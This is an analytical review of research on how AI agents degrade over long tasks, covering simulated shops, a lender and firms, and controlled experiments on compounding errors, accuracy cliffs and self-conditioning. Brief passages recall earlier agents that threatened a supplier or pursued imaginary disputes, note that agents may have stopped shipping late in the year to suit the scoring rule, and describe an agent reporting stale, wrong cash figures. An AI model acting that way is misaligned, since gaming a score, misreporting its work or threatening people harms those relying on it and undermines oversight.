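A GPT-5.5 run in Business Arena shows how much those rules matter. On day 19 the agent had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, including two products that hardly anyone was buying. According to Pan and colleagues, it stopped its existing pricing script and sold off the slow stock. It then wrote a new program that restored prices with a safe margin, passed freight and tariff costs on to buyers and paused advertising, and the business kept going. In E-Commerce Bench, clearing stock brings in only 10% of what the goods cost, so an agent in the same position would raise much less cash. The two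 studies also ran the model inside different programs, so the rules may not be the only reason for the different outcomes.

The Qwen3.5-Plus failures took longer. In the run that ended on 11 May, described earlier, the agent sold only 1,428 units in 130 days and placed 12 of its 24 orders with fraudulent suppliers. About a quarter of the suppliers in the simulation are fraudulent, and they either inflate their prices or send short or faulty deliveries. Fan and colleagues identify stock that never sells as the usual cause of bankruptcy.

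In 49 of the 90 runs, the shop's cash reached its lowest point in January. This suggests that gradual degradation doesn't explain the bankruptcies, since we would then expect the danger to grow over time. But a low balance is not a reliable sign of trouble. Of the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two biggest earners, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, kept the smallest average cash buffers.

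### What slipped in the shops that survived

The models handled the daily routine well, and 17 of the 18 shipped an average of more than 99.4% of orders on time. GPT-5.5 is listed at 60% only because its two bankrupt runs sold nothing and count as zero. Orders that an agent fails to ship within two days are cancelled, and these cancellations cluster at the start and end of the year, with 46 in the first 14 days and 115 in the last 14.

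The agents may have had a reason to stop shipping, although the late cluster looks like fatigue. Their instructions said they would be scored on the money in the bank and the platform wallet. Payment for an order shipped in the last nine days could not reach the wallet before the year ended, and shipping costs money up front. The actual score also counted payments still waiting with the platform. Fan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

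The paper tested whether shops collapse late in the year, as people often assume happens in long runs. Growth dropped after the first quarter, with a paired t-statistic of −3.95 (anything beyond about −2 would be unlikely to arise by chance). The final weeks were flat, with no further fall, and the paper concludes that the idea of late-year collapse is only partly right. Growth could also have slowed without the agent getting worse. An agent can run at most four shops, and the simulation caps demand for each shop and product category, so a business that starts from nothing will grow quickly and then slow as it fills its capacity.

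Bargaining provides stronger evidence of decline. Agents buy all their stock by negotiating with suppliers. Each supplier has a hidden minimum price for each item, which never changes, so an agent's past purchases show prices that the supplier can accept again. Across 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing prices down.

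Fan and colleagues measure this with a figure called AnchorRatio. For each repeat purchase, they work out how much more the agent paid than its own best earlier price, and they average these overpayments. They then shuffle the order of the same prices 400 times and divide the real average by the shuffled one. Suppose an agent buys an item at ¥80, then ¥90, then ¥100. The second and third purchases overpay by ¥10 and ¥20, or ¥15 on average. The average over all six possible orders of these prices is about ¥8.30, so the ratio is 1.8. An agent that paid the same prices in the opposite order would score zero. (The real measure uses positions within the bargaining range in place of yuan.)

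The median model scored 1.37. Fifteen models did worse than their shuffled prices by more than two standard deviations, which means their prices tended to creep up. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, at 0.83, did better than its shuffled prices by the same margin. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.92, which is within the range expected by chance.

Sixteen models also kept a smaller share of the bargaining range in the second half of the year than in the first, and for 17 models, a larger share of negotiations late in the year were with fraudulent suppliers. Of the 1,141 deals that agents struck with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for items they bought from the same fraudster at least twice. Faulty goods partly explain these repeat purchases. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent checked a smartphone's return record, found no returns and ordered more before customers had had time to send the first ones back.

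It is unclear why bargaining got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest three reasons but can't separate them with their data. The program deletes old text, including the prices an agent once won. Agents barely use the notes that survive deletion. And nothing updates the model itself during a run. There is some sign of forgetting, because 746 of 2,180 searches of the catalogue and the supplier list exactly repeated an earlier search, but the repeats took only 83 of the 219,000 simulated minutes in each year-long run. Lack of time may be a fourth reason. A message to a supplier takes 30 minutes of a 600-minute working day, so a busier shop has less time to haggle over each order, and accepting a slightly worse price could be sensible. Fan and colleagues judge that the money lost in bargaining was small per deal and never fatal.

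The models' neglect of pricing is easier to see. Only 0.66% of all tool calls changed a price, and half of the models changed prices fewer than three times a year on average, even though the season, promotions and the shop's reputation kept shifting demand. This neglect is harder to call a decline, because an agent that never adjusts its prices behaves no worse in December than in February, even though those prices fit the market less and less.

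The team that makes the Qwen models produced these results, and it ranked its own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview first on learning and first among the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). It ranks learning by AnchorRatio because that measure separates 53 of 153 pairs of models, while the half-year comparison separates 15. The choice looks reasonable, and the team also published its code and ranked its own Qwen3.5-Plus last. But Pan and colleagues, who work in another part of Alibaba, rank the models differently. They place Qwen3.8-Max-Preview ninth of 15 and Gemini 3.1 Pro first, though Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 14th of 18 in E-Commerce Bench and went bankrupt twice. Five runs per model is also a small sample, given that Qwen3.7-Max earned 57 times as much in its best year as in its worst.

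### The lender: working from last month's figures

In EnterpriseArena, the agent is the finance chief of a consumer lender that starts with $15 million in cash. Each month it can use tools to look up information, then take one of three actions: close the books, which produces accurate accounts; ask investors or banks for money, which takes one to six months to arrive; or do nothing. Han and colleagues describe two failed runs in detail.

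In month 0, GPT-5.4 made nine tool calls and worked out the main danger, that new lending uses up cash before any interest comes in. It then ran a forecast on the tool's default settings. The forecast showed cash doubling in a year, and the model dismissed the danger. Over the next 26 months it made 11 tool calls, and in 15 of those months it made none. It never closed the books or asked for money.

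This seemed to work for two years, as cash rose from $15 million to a peak of $40.3 million in month 24. Cash then fell steeply. In month 27 the agent wrote that the company had $37.4 million, but that was the previous month's balance, and the true figure was $34.4 million. By month 34 only $1.9 million was left. The balance recovered to about $15 million by month 52 without any action from the agent. Late in the run, the agent stopped using tools apart from one forecast in month 46. In month 58 it described the cash position as healthy at $6.3 million, but that was again the previous month's balance, and the company had only $0.55 million. The run ended in month 59.

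In this run, the agent's cash rose, crashed, recovered and crashed again. The agent used its tools to look up information mostly in the first month, then nearly stopped. A monitor that tracked only cash would have shown no problem until after month 24. The run doesn't fit the definition of a meltdown, because the agent's sentences stayed coherent and its reasoning each month was sensible, though based on a wrong number.

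The failed run of Qwen3.5-397B had the opposite problem. Over 34 months the agent ran 45 cash forecasts and checked market data 46 times, but it looked at its bank balance only nine times and never opened the company's financial documents. Its loan portfolio shrank while it planned for growth of 3%, and each new forecast confirmed the plan. As cash fell, it forecast more often. In month 33, with $261,000 left, it finally asked for money, but the money could not arrive in time.

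Both agents set a plan in the first month and did not revise it when events went against it. These are hand-picked cases, though, and the results across the 11 models only partly fit the diagnosis. Good accounts may be necessary for survival, but they were not enough. Two experienced finance professionals, who both survived all 132 months, devoted 94% of their actions to closing the books. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model that survived 80% of its runs, used 28% of its actions this way. But Claude Haiku 4.5 used 26% and survived only one run in five, and Mistral-Small-24B used 20% and never survived.

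### Losing money from the first week

CEO Arena makes it possible to study slow loss separately from bankruptcy, because most of its companies lost money without going bankrupt. Each company started with $500,000 in cash and some stock, worth $516,000 in all. The agents set prices, orders, advertising and research budgets once a week. Across the 27 markets that Yan and colleagues ran, 145 of the 216 companies finished with less than they started with, but only 16 went bankrupt.

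ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 ran nine of the 16 bankrupt companies, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran three each, and DeepSeek V4 Flash ran one. Gemini 3.8 Flash never went bankrupt but still lost $120,000 on average. Claude Sonnet 5 lost an average of $314,000 per company, mostly in companies that didn't go bankrupt. Even if its three bankrupt companies lost everything, the other 21 must have lost about $286,000 each on average, more than half of what they started with, and they were still trading on day 500.

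However, losses alone do not show that an agent got worse. Yan and colleagues included a company run by a fixed rule instead of a language model, and it lost $47,000 on average. A rule cannot forget or lose focus, so part of the loss comes from eight companies competing for limited customers. Five of the eight models did worse than the rule. The three that did better, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max, were also the only ones to make money on average, and Qwen's margin was small enough to change sign when the researchers repeated the runs.

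The study plots each company's daily cash and marks each bankruptcy, but it uses these curves as illustrations and ranks the agents by their final value. It does not test whether losses sped up as the runs went on. From the agents' notes and decisions, the authors hypothesize that the winners did well because they matched spending to the demand they saw. For instance, GPT-6 Astra kept trimming stock and unused capacity, and GPT-5.6 Sol spent heavily but shrank its company when demand weakened.

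In Business Arena, much of the loss comes from habits that were bad from the start. The weakest model, MiniMax M2.5, finished with an average of $20,856 of its initial $80,000. Its fines for trading without the required permits averaged $51,750 a run, equal to almost nine tenths of what it lost. In one run, its pricing program charged the same price in every country, although the agent had noted that costs differed between routes. As a result, 98 of its 142 orders sold below cost. Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22% of its capital, so its shop had little stock to sell while it paid fixed daily costs.

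Agents in Business Arena can write programs that run parts of the shop, and a flaw in such a program repeats with every order. The resulting steady loss looks like gradual degradation on a chart of net worth, although the agent's work is not getting worse. Outdated information adds to the loss when the market changes. After a change in tariffs, Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate, recalculated its prices and paused sales to the United States until it could pass the risk to buyers. The order that Pan and colleagues traced to these steps earned $2,136. MiniMax M2.5 reopened the same route without checking the new tariff and lost $34 on the order they traced.

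Human experts designed a strategy that used only information the agents could see. It reached $436,195 in the same market, more than twice the best model's average.

### Do agents still melt down?

The main results of the four studies don't include any agent that threatened its supplier, reported a cybercrime or repeated one sentence for a thousand messages. The best evidence of a change comes from E-Commerce Bench, which stops a run if the model goes three turns without calling a tool. All 90 runs instead ended on the last day of the year or in bankruptcy. The o3-mini run that wrote its tool calls as ordinary sentences would have triggered this rule almost immediately.

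The rule catches only one kind of breakdown. An agent like Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used its email tool every day to pursue an imaginary dispute, would never trigger it. Fan and colleagues also scanned every run for ten failure patterns, using one mechanical test for each. The tests they explain check for overdrafts, payments to fraudsters, opening prices accepted without haggling, repeated searches and cancelled orders. These tests use account records and tool calls, so an agent that wrote delusional messages but still shipped its orders would pass them.

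Two other simulations make a long meltdown less likely by regularly clearing the conversation. EnterpriseArena does this every month and CEO Arena every week, and only the agent's own notes and a short briefing carry over. In 2025, agents kept rereading their own alarmed messages, and a reset would remove most of that text. A lack of meltdowns in these two simulations may therefore be due to the resets as much as to better models. Resets do not remove every false belief. GPT-5.4 carried an outdated bank balance from month to month, perhaps through its notes.

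Outside the simulations, the oddest behaviour reported for newer models is still the overnight exchange between the two agents in Anthropic's shop, which staff found by reading the messages. Nobody has published a similar reading of all the 2026 runs. Even if none of the 90 E-Commerce Bench runs had a meltdown, 90 runs could be too few for a rare one to occur.

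## In controlled experiments, does performance fall smoothly or suddenly?

In a simulated business, an agent's balance can fall because of the market or the payment rules as well as the agent's own mistakes. Controlled experiments remove most of this ambiguity, because the tasks are small puzzles and a program can check every step against the right answer. Two such studies from 2026 reach seemingly opposite conclusions. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, the engineer Shubhra Mittal finds that success declines smoothly as tasks get longer. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Xinyuan Song and Zekun Cai find that it drops abruptly, which they compare to water reaching its boiling point.

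The results differ less than they seem to. Mittal's figures for tool use contain drops too steep to fit the smooth curve, while Song and Cai's drop appears as the puzzle gets bigger rather than as the run gets longer. Both main results are also curves of success rates, so neither shows how a single run went wrong.

### A law of compounding errors

Suppose that a task takes H steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability r, and that one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps fail independently of one another, then

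chance of success = rᴴ.

The geometric law describes an agent that has a constant 1 − r chance of making a mistake at each step and never repairs one. With r = 0.99, such an agent would finish 90% of 10-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

Mittal tested the law on nine models, from Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. Most of them came out in 2024 and several were small even then. Over 10,664 runs, the models did four kinds of task:

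- Ledger: keep several account balances up to date through a series of operations, then report one of them.
- Refchain: follow one variable through a series of assignments, with distractors mixed in, and report its final value.
- Cipher: apply a series of edits to a short string of characters and report the result.
- ToolQA: follow a hidden chain for a set number of links, using a tool that reveals only the next link each time.

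Only ToolQA requires the agent to choose its own actions, while the other three give it instructions one after another.

For each of the 36 combinations of nine models and four tasks, Mittal fitted three curves to the success rates at different lengths: the geometric law, a straight line, and a threshold, where success stays high up to some length and then drops. The geometric curve scored best in 28 combinations on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The other eight had a threshold or cliff shape, with strong models staying near-perfect until a critical length.

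The criterion only identifies which of the three curves fits best, and even that curve may fit badly. The task also mattered almost as much as the model. Excluding ToolQA, performance fell most steeply on Cipher for every model, because one misapplied edit early in the task spoils everything after it. For the strongest models, performance fell least steeply on Refchain, perhaps because a mistake on a distractor does no harm. If so, fewer than 16 steps have to go right in a 16-step Refchain task, and H in the formula overstates the task's effective length.

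### Tool use up to sixteen steps

Under the geometric law, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, from p to p². The loss, p − p², is largest at p = 50%, where it is 25 percentage points, so a larger drop from one doubling would count against the law. The table gives Mittal's success rates on ToolQA, and the last column shows the largest drop between neighbouring lengths.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Largest drop in one doubling (points) |
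|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 40 |

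All eight models that ever succeeded lost more than 25 points in a single doubling. Mixing easy and hard versions of the task would not reconcile the law with these drops, because the 25-point limit would apply to each version and therefore to their average. Every rate in the table is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain some of the drops, such as DeepSeek-V3's 40 points, but drops of 74 or 80 points are much harder to explain that way.

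Compounding errors don't predict some of the table's results. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at four or eight, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better at four than at two. Mittal also describes eight of the nine models as at or near perfect at the shortest length, but in the table only seven were, and the other two scored 0% and 20%. The results stop at 16 steps because the budget for model calls ran out before the longest ToolQA tasks could finish.

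On this task, the drop in success was closer to a sudden collapse than to a smooth geometric decline. Mittal also concludes that eventual collapse is mathematically certain because r never reached 1 on any non-trivial task. That conclusion follows only if an agent cannot notice and correct its errors.

### Does the number of steps matter, or the amount of text?

A longer task usually means more text in the context window, so the text itself might cause the decline. Mittal tried to separate the effects of task length and amount of text by giving the models the same Ledger, Refchain and Cipher problems in three formats. In the natural format, the model got one instruction per turn and could see the whole history. In the compressed format, it got the same instructions over the same number of turns, but saw only recent history and a carried-over record of the current state. In the padded format,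 it got every instruction in a single message.

The natural format gave the best results at every length from 2 to 32 steps. To compare the rates of decline, Mittal measured how much the logarithm of the odds of success changed with each doubling of length. The slope was −0.44 for the natural format, −0.69 for the compressed one and −0.40 for the padded one. If a model succeeded 80% of the time at two steps in every format, these slopes would reduce its success rate at 32 steps to about 41% in the natural format, 20% in the compressed one and 45% in the padded one. The difference between the natural and compressed slopes is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶). The natural and padded slopes were statistically indistinguishable, although the padded format started from a lower level.

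Mittal concludes that the number of operations causes the decline, not the length of the text. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that cutting the history made these models worse. The compressed format shortened the text by removing things the model had written and might still need, so it tested the loss of information as much as the effect of length. In the other two formats, the text grew with the number of operations, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. A cleaner test would hold the number of operations fixed and add irrelevant text.

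The tasks were also short. Thirty-two brief instructions take up very little of a modern context window, whereas E-Commerce Bench lets an agent's record reach 120,000 tokens before deleting anything. The vending-machine simulation gave the opposite result for GPT-4o mini, whose agents did worse with more memory. One difference is that answering a Ledger problem requires much of its history, while a shopkeeping agent's record is full of old emails and, in bad runs, its own alarmed messages.

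### A projection that does not follow from its formula

Mittal uses the geometric law to estimate how often agents would succeed on well-known benchmarks and in real deployments. The mean measured reliability per step, r, was 0.61, and Mittal projects success rates of 0.42 for 8-step tasks and 0.24 for 100-step tasks. But with r = 0.61, the law gives a success rate of about 0.02 at 8 steps and effectively zero at 100. No single value of r fits both projections, because 0.42 at 8 steps requires r ≈ 0.90 and 0.24 at 100 steps requires r ≈ 0.986.

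Averaging could explain the gap, because the mean of many powers is not the power of the mean. If one model has r = 1 and another has r = 0.2, their mean reliability is 0.6 and 0.6⁸ is about 0.02, yet about half of their eight-step tasks succeed. In an invented mix with the right mean reliability, 0.61, 24% of the model-task combinations never fail a step, 26% have r = 0.95, and the remaining half have r = 0.25.

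| Steps | 0.61 to that power | Projection in the study | Average over the invented mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.0006 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30 | below 0.000001 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The invented mix comes within 0.01 of every projected value. This makes it plausible that Mittal averaged over unlike combinations, but doesn't prove it, since the study says only that the law was applied to the mean. If Mittal did, the projected 0.24 at 100 steps would mean that about a quarter of the combinations nearly always succeed at that length and the rest nearly always fail, not that any one agent has a 24% chance of finishing a 100-step job. The smooth decline from 0.42 to 0.24 would come from mixing the combinations, just as an average over many runs can fall gradually when each run stops suddenly.

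### The law meets newer models

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test, with more recent models and longer chains. Its 19 models did tasks that involve sending requests to other programs, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Each task was a single subtask or a chain of up to 20, and each model tried each task five times. The models passed 93% of the single subtasks and 61% of the 20-subtask chains. The second figure rises to 74% without the chains that no model ever passed, which may have had faulty instructions.

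Wan and colleagues then multiplied the pass rates of the matching subtasks, as the geometric law requires when steps differ in difficulty. The models' pass rate on the 20-subtask chains was 33 percentage points higher than this product, so the law underestimated their performance. On Mittal's ToolQA, it overestimated the performance of the strongest models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 87% at eight steps, from which the law predicts 76% at 16 steps, but it scored 13%.

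The structure of the chains may account for much of the difference. The benchmark's designers deliberately kept the links between subtasks sparse, and an agent had to do only the earlier work that the final goal depended on. Successful runs on the cleaned set of 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. If only four subtasks in a chain had to succeed, a 93% success rate on each would give 0.93⁴, or about 75%, close to the observed 74%. This calculation is only an illustration, because agents might also have repaired errors along the way, but it shows that the law cannot be tested without knowing how many steps a task requires.

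In the cleaned set, 77% of failed runs did the work correctly and left the system in the right state, but then gave a wrong or badly formed final answer. Most failed runs therefore neither degraded gradually nor collapsed partway through. The geometric law, which assumes equally reliable steps, predicts failures spread along the whole chain instead.

The pass rates do not show how much the models differed in consistency. The models were within seven points of one another when a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded, but 44 points apart when all five had to succeed. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) likewise found that single-attempt success and consistency over repeated attempts diverge as tasks get longer.

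Other studies depart from the law in the opposite direction. *The Horizon Gap* cites work on coding agents in which failures clustered at one stage of the run, and other work in which runs showed measurable strain before they failed. The survey calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The alternative it suggests is that runs split into those that go fine and those that derail badly, with a trigger nobody can yet predict reliably.

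### A cliff in a puzzle

Song and Cai looked for this kind of split. Their agent solves a puzzle called StatefulPuzzle by moving objects between rooms and containers to complete a series of subgoals. They varied the state size, which is the number of rooms, containers and items the agent has to track, and the dependency, which is the number of conditions that must hold before the agent can complete each subgoal. In the main experiment, they crossed four state sizes (5, 10, 20 and 40) with four levels of dependency (1, 2, 4 and 6) and ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The agent had up to 40 steps per puzzle.

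| State size | Dependency 1 | Dependency 2 | Dependency 4 | Dependency 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before collecting the data, the researchers decided to count a drop as a cliff if a statistical test at the 1% level showed that the success rate fell by more than 30 percentage points between two neighbouring cells. The result easily met this criterion, since at the lowest dependency the agent solved all 100 puzzles of size 10 and none of the 100 of size 20.

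The 30-point threshold is useful because it exceeds 25 points, the largest drop the geometric law allows when the state size doubles. The result rules out a law in which each extra object multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, but it doesn't rule out every smooth curve. If the agent had to avoid confusing any two objects, doubling the state size would roughly quadruple the number of pairs and change a success rate of p to about p⁴, a drop of up to 47 points. Mittal's ToolQA drops also exceed 30 points for all eight models that ever succeeded, although with 15 attempts per cell, only four would pass the same formal test.

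Doubling the state size at each level leaves wide gaps between measurements, so a fairly gradual decline between 10 and 20 could look sudden. Song and Cai therefore tested every size from 11 to 19 at the lowest dependency. The agent solved all 50 puzzles at size 12, 39 of 50 at size 13, 26 of 50 at size 14 and 1 of 78 at size 15. Performance fell from perfect to almost nothing over three extra objects, but not in a single step, and the researchers say they are not claiming a phase transition in the strict physical sense.

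### How far to trust the cliff

Song and Cai built three environments and ran a pilot test to choose one for the main experiment, using two models and 10 attempts per level. Their rule required success to fall steadily as dependency rose, to follow the same shape in both models, and to drop by at least 20 points. In GraphNav, a navigation task, the two models produced different shapes. In ToolDAG, a task about chaining tool calls, the drops were too small. Only StatefulPuzzle passed. Because the researchers chose it partly for its large drops, a cliff there is weak evidence of how common cliffs are. However, they fixed the rule in advance and reported the two failures. The rule was also based on dependency, while the steepest drop was along state size, so they did not select directly for the result they reported.

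Larger state sizes also add subgoals, from three at size 10 to four at size 20 and six at size 40, so larger puzzles need more work within the same 40 steps. Some of the zeros could come from agents that ran out of steps. GPT-4o mini solved 46% of the size-20 puzzles at the lowest dependency, so 40 steps can be enough, but a less efficient agent might still run out. The researchers varied the number of steps only at state size 10 and dependency 6, where success was 12% with 40 steps and 32% with 80.

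That side experiment bears on whether the cliff is caused by the length of a run. A finer scan from 22 to 55 steps found no point at which a single extra step tips the agent into collapse, although the study's abstract suggests that this can happen. Success varied between 0% and 12%, and Song and Cai withdrew their expectation of a critical length. The cliff is a limit on how complicated a situation the agent can track, and a run can last a long time without reaching it.

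The numbers near the boundary are also noisy. Four side experiments used size 10 and dependency 6 as their baseline, and their success rates at that setting were 8%, 12%, 20% and 40%. With 25 runs, as in the experiment on steps, the measured rate can easily be 15 points off the true one, although 40% still looks high beside the 20% in the main grid. We can't learn much from comparing neighbouring settings in this region.

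Other models' success rates fell less sharply or at other sizes. At the lowest dependency, GPT-4o mini's success fell from 99% at size 5 to 92% at size 10 and 46% at size 20, a much gentler decline over the same doublings. Song and Cai interpret such differences as the same boundary occurring at larger sizes in stronger models. The estimated sizes at which success falls below 50% only partly support this. They are about 14 objects for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, so the estimate for GPT-4o mini is higher than for the larger GPT-4o. All these models are small or old, and all ran inside the same program. It is unknown whether the best models of late 2026 have a similar boundary at some larger size.

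### What neither curve shows about a single run

Success can drop sharply as puzzles get harder even if performance declines steadily within each run. For example, an agent's record of the puzzle might start at 100% accuracy and lose exactly 2 percentage points per step, and the agent might be able to finish only if the record is at least 50% accurate. It would then solve every puzzle that takes up to 25 steps and none that takes more, so its success rate would fall from 100% to 0% with one extra step.

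A smooth success curve, like a smooth average over many runs, can hide sudden breakdowns. An agent with a constant 5% chance per step of breaking down completely would finish 60% of 10-step tasks and 36% of 20-step tasks, yet every failed run would have broken down in a single step. Both studies also took measurements during the runs.

Mittal scored each step separately and found that accuracy in longer runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal treats this as evidence that the hazard rises as a run goes on. But the hazard concerns only runs that have made no error so far, and these figures average over all the runs, including those that had already gone wrong. Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered after their first error, which alone would pull the average down. Suppose every run has a constant 10% chance of a first error at each step and gets every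 later step wrong. In nine-step runs, accuracy would average 81% in the first third and 43% in the last, even though the hazard never rose and each run that failed did so abruptly.

A gradual loss of skill could produce the same fall. Measuring accuracy among runs that had made no error yet would separate the two. In Mittal's data, the first error came about a third of the way through on average. In 21% of runs, the program could not read at least one reply as a valid action, and this fault became more common as tasks got longer. The o3-mini agent that wrote its tool calls as ordinary sentences was an extreme example of the fault.

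Song and Cai use a more direct measurement. At each step, their agent lists everything it believes about the puzzle, and they compare that list with the simulator's true list using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of facts in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If the agent lists eight facts, six of them true, and the true list has ten, the score is 6 out of 12, or 0.5. They count the tracked state as failed when the average score over five steps drops below 0.5, and the plan as failed from the first action that breaks the puzzle's rules.

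In most of the collapsed runs compared, the tracked state failed before the agent made its first invalid move, with a median lead of two steps, and no run clearly showed the opposite order. The agent is probably planning sensibly from an incorrect record of the state, so its mistakes can look like poor planning. For example, it walks to a room to fetch a key that it has already moved.

The researchers originally predicted that the tracked state, the validity of actions and the agent's checks on itself would all fail together. The data did not support that prediction. They then used the same data to develop the account in which the state fails first, so it needs a fresh experiment to confirm it. The timing also depends on the threshold they chose. A record that slid from 1.0 to 0.49 over 30 steps and one that fell there in a single step would both count as failing when they crossed 0.5, so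 a two-step lead doesn't show whether the record was lost gradually. In a run of up to 40 steps, though, two steps is a short interval between losing track of the puzzle and acting on the error.

Outside the laboratory puzzles, the interval between a fault and its visible symptom can look much longer. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and mark the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault entered 18% of the way into the run, and the visible symptom followed after a median of another 67% of the run. If the risk of a fault were low and constant, first faults would be spread evenly, with a median near 50%. These runs therefore seem to have been most at risk early on, although looking for the earliest fault biases the results toward earlier points in the run.

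The long delay is weak evidence about how performance changed during a run. Wang and colleagues date the symptom to the step where the agent gives its failing answer, or to the end of the run if it gives none. An agent that picked the wrong website at the second step and kept working on it until the end would therefore show a long delay whether its work got steadily worse or stayed equally good.

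## What turns a small error into a lasting breakdown?

Agents often make small errors, and many do no harm. An error leads to a lasting breakdown when something preserves it or makes it grow. It may stay in the record and make further errors more likely, or it may occur during a stretch of repetitive work that has become too long for the model. The agent may also lose the information it needs to notice the error, or stop checking.

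### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

At every step of a long run, the model rereads its own earlier output, including its errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those errors make new ones more likely, using a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right would have had a 50% chance of completing about 69.

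Accuracy on individual turns also fell as runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the new total follows from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Adding errors to the history lowered it further, an effect they call self-conditioning.

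Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was clean, but they also got worse as the share of errors in it rose. The researchers suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. At turn 100, the Qwen3 reasoning models were equally accurate whether all their earlier answers were right or all were wrong. Their training may have made them aim for correct answers rather than likely ones. The program also deletes their earlier working from the record, which leaves them less to imitate. Removing earlier history helped the other models too, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve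 the problem. However, this measure gives full marks to a model that adds correctly to a wrong total, so the result shows that reasoning kept mistakes from multiplying, but not that it repaired existing ones.

Self-conditioning could produce either gradual degradation or abrupt collapse, depending on its strength. Suppose the chance of a mistake at the next step is 1%, plus b times the share of recent answers that were wrong. If b is less than 1, the share of mistakes settles at 1%/(1 − b), which is 2% when b is 0.5 and 10% when b is 0.9, so the run would get worse for a while and then level off. If b is 1 or more, the share has no stable level below 100%, and a few early mistakes can lead to a run that makes nothing but mistakes.

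In extreme cases, an agent repeats the same action in a loop. In one example from *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, tried to save a file, received an error and sent exactly the same call four more times. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that when a coding agent took ten repetitive actions in a row, it failed its task 89% of the time. Simple changes to the program reduced the repetition but did not seem to help the agent solve more tasks, so the loops may have been mostly a sign that the agent was already stuck.

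### Repetition that holds and then fails

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied long single answers instead of many turns. They asked five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to repeat one small operation N times. The three tasks were replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics that combine by fixed rules. The models could not run code, and an answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

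Hou and colleagues rejected the geometric law, with its constant chance of error, for all 19 combinations of model and task that they tested. Success stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than the law allows. They describe the curve with the formula

success rate = exp(−β₀ × N × αᴺ⁻¹).

Here β₀ is the error rate per position in a very short task, and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each position added to the task. If α is 1, the error rate is constant. Fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Even an α of 1.02 makes the error rate seven times higher at 100 positions than at one. The table compares an invented case (β₀ = 0.002, α = 1.02) with a constant error rate, where both reach 50% success at the same length.

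| Positions | Success with a growing error rate | Success with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 91% |
| 25 | 92% | 80% |
| 50 | 77% | 64% |
| 77 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 24% | 41% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 26% |

Hou and colleagues call the fall an "accuracy cliff", which is a little strong. The length at which half the answers were wrong ranged from 7 to 344 positions. Success fell from 80% to 20% as length increased by 0.61 to 1.55 times that halfway length. With a constant error rate per position, the same fall would take an increase of exactly twice the halfway length, so the real curves were roughly 1.3 to 3 times as steep. The formula is one of several that fit, and a stretched exponential fitted better in 14 of the 19 cases. Like Mittal's success curves, these curves do not show where in a single answer the errors began.

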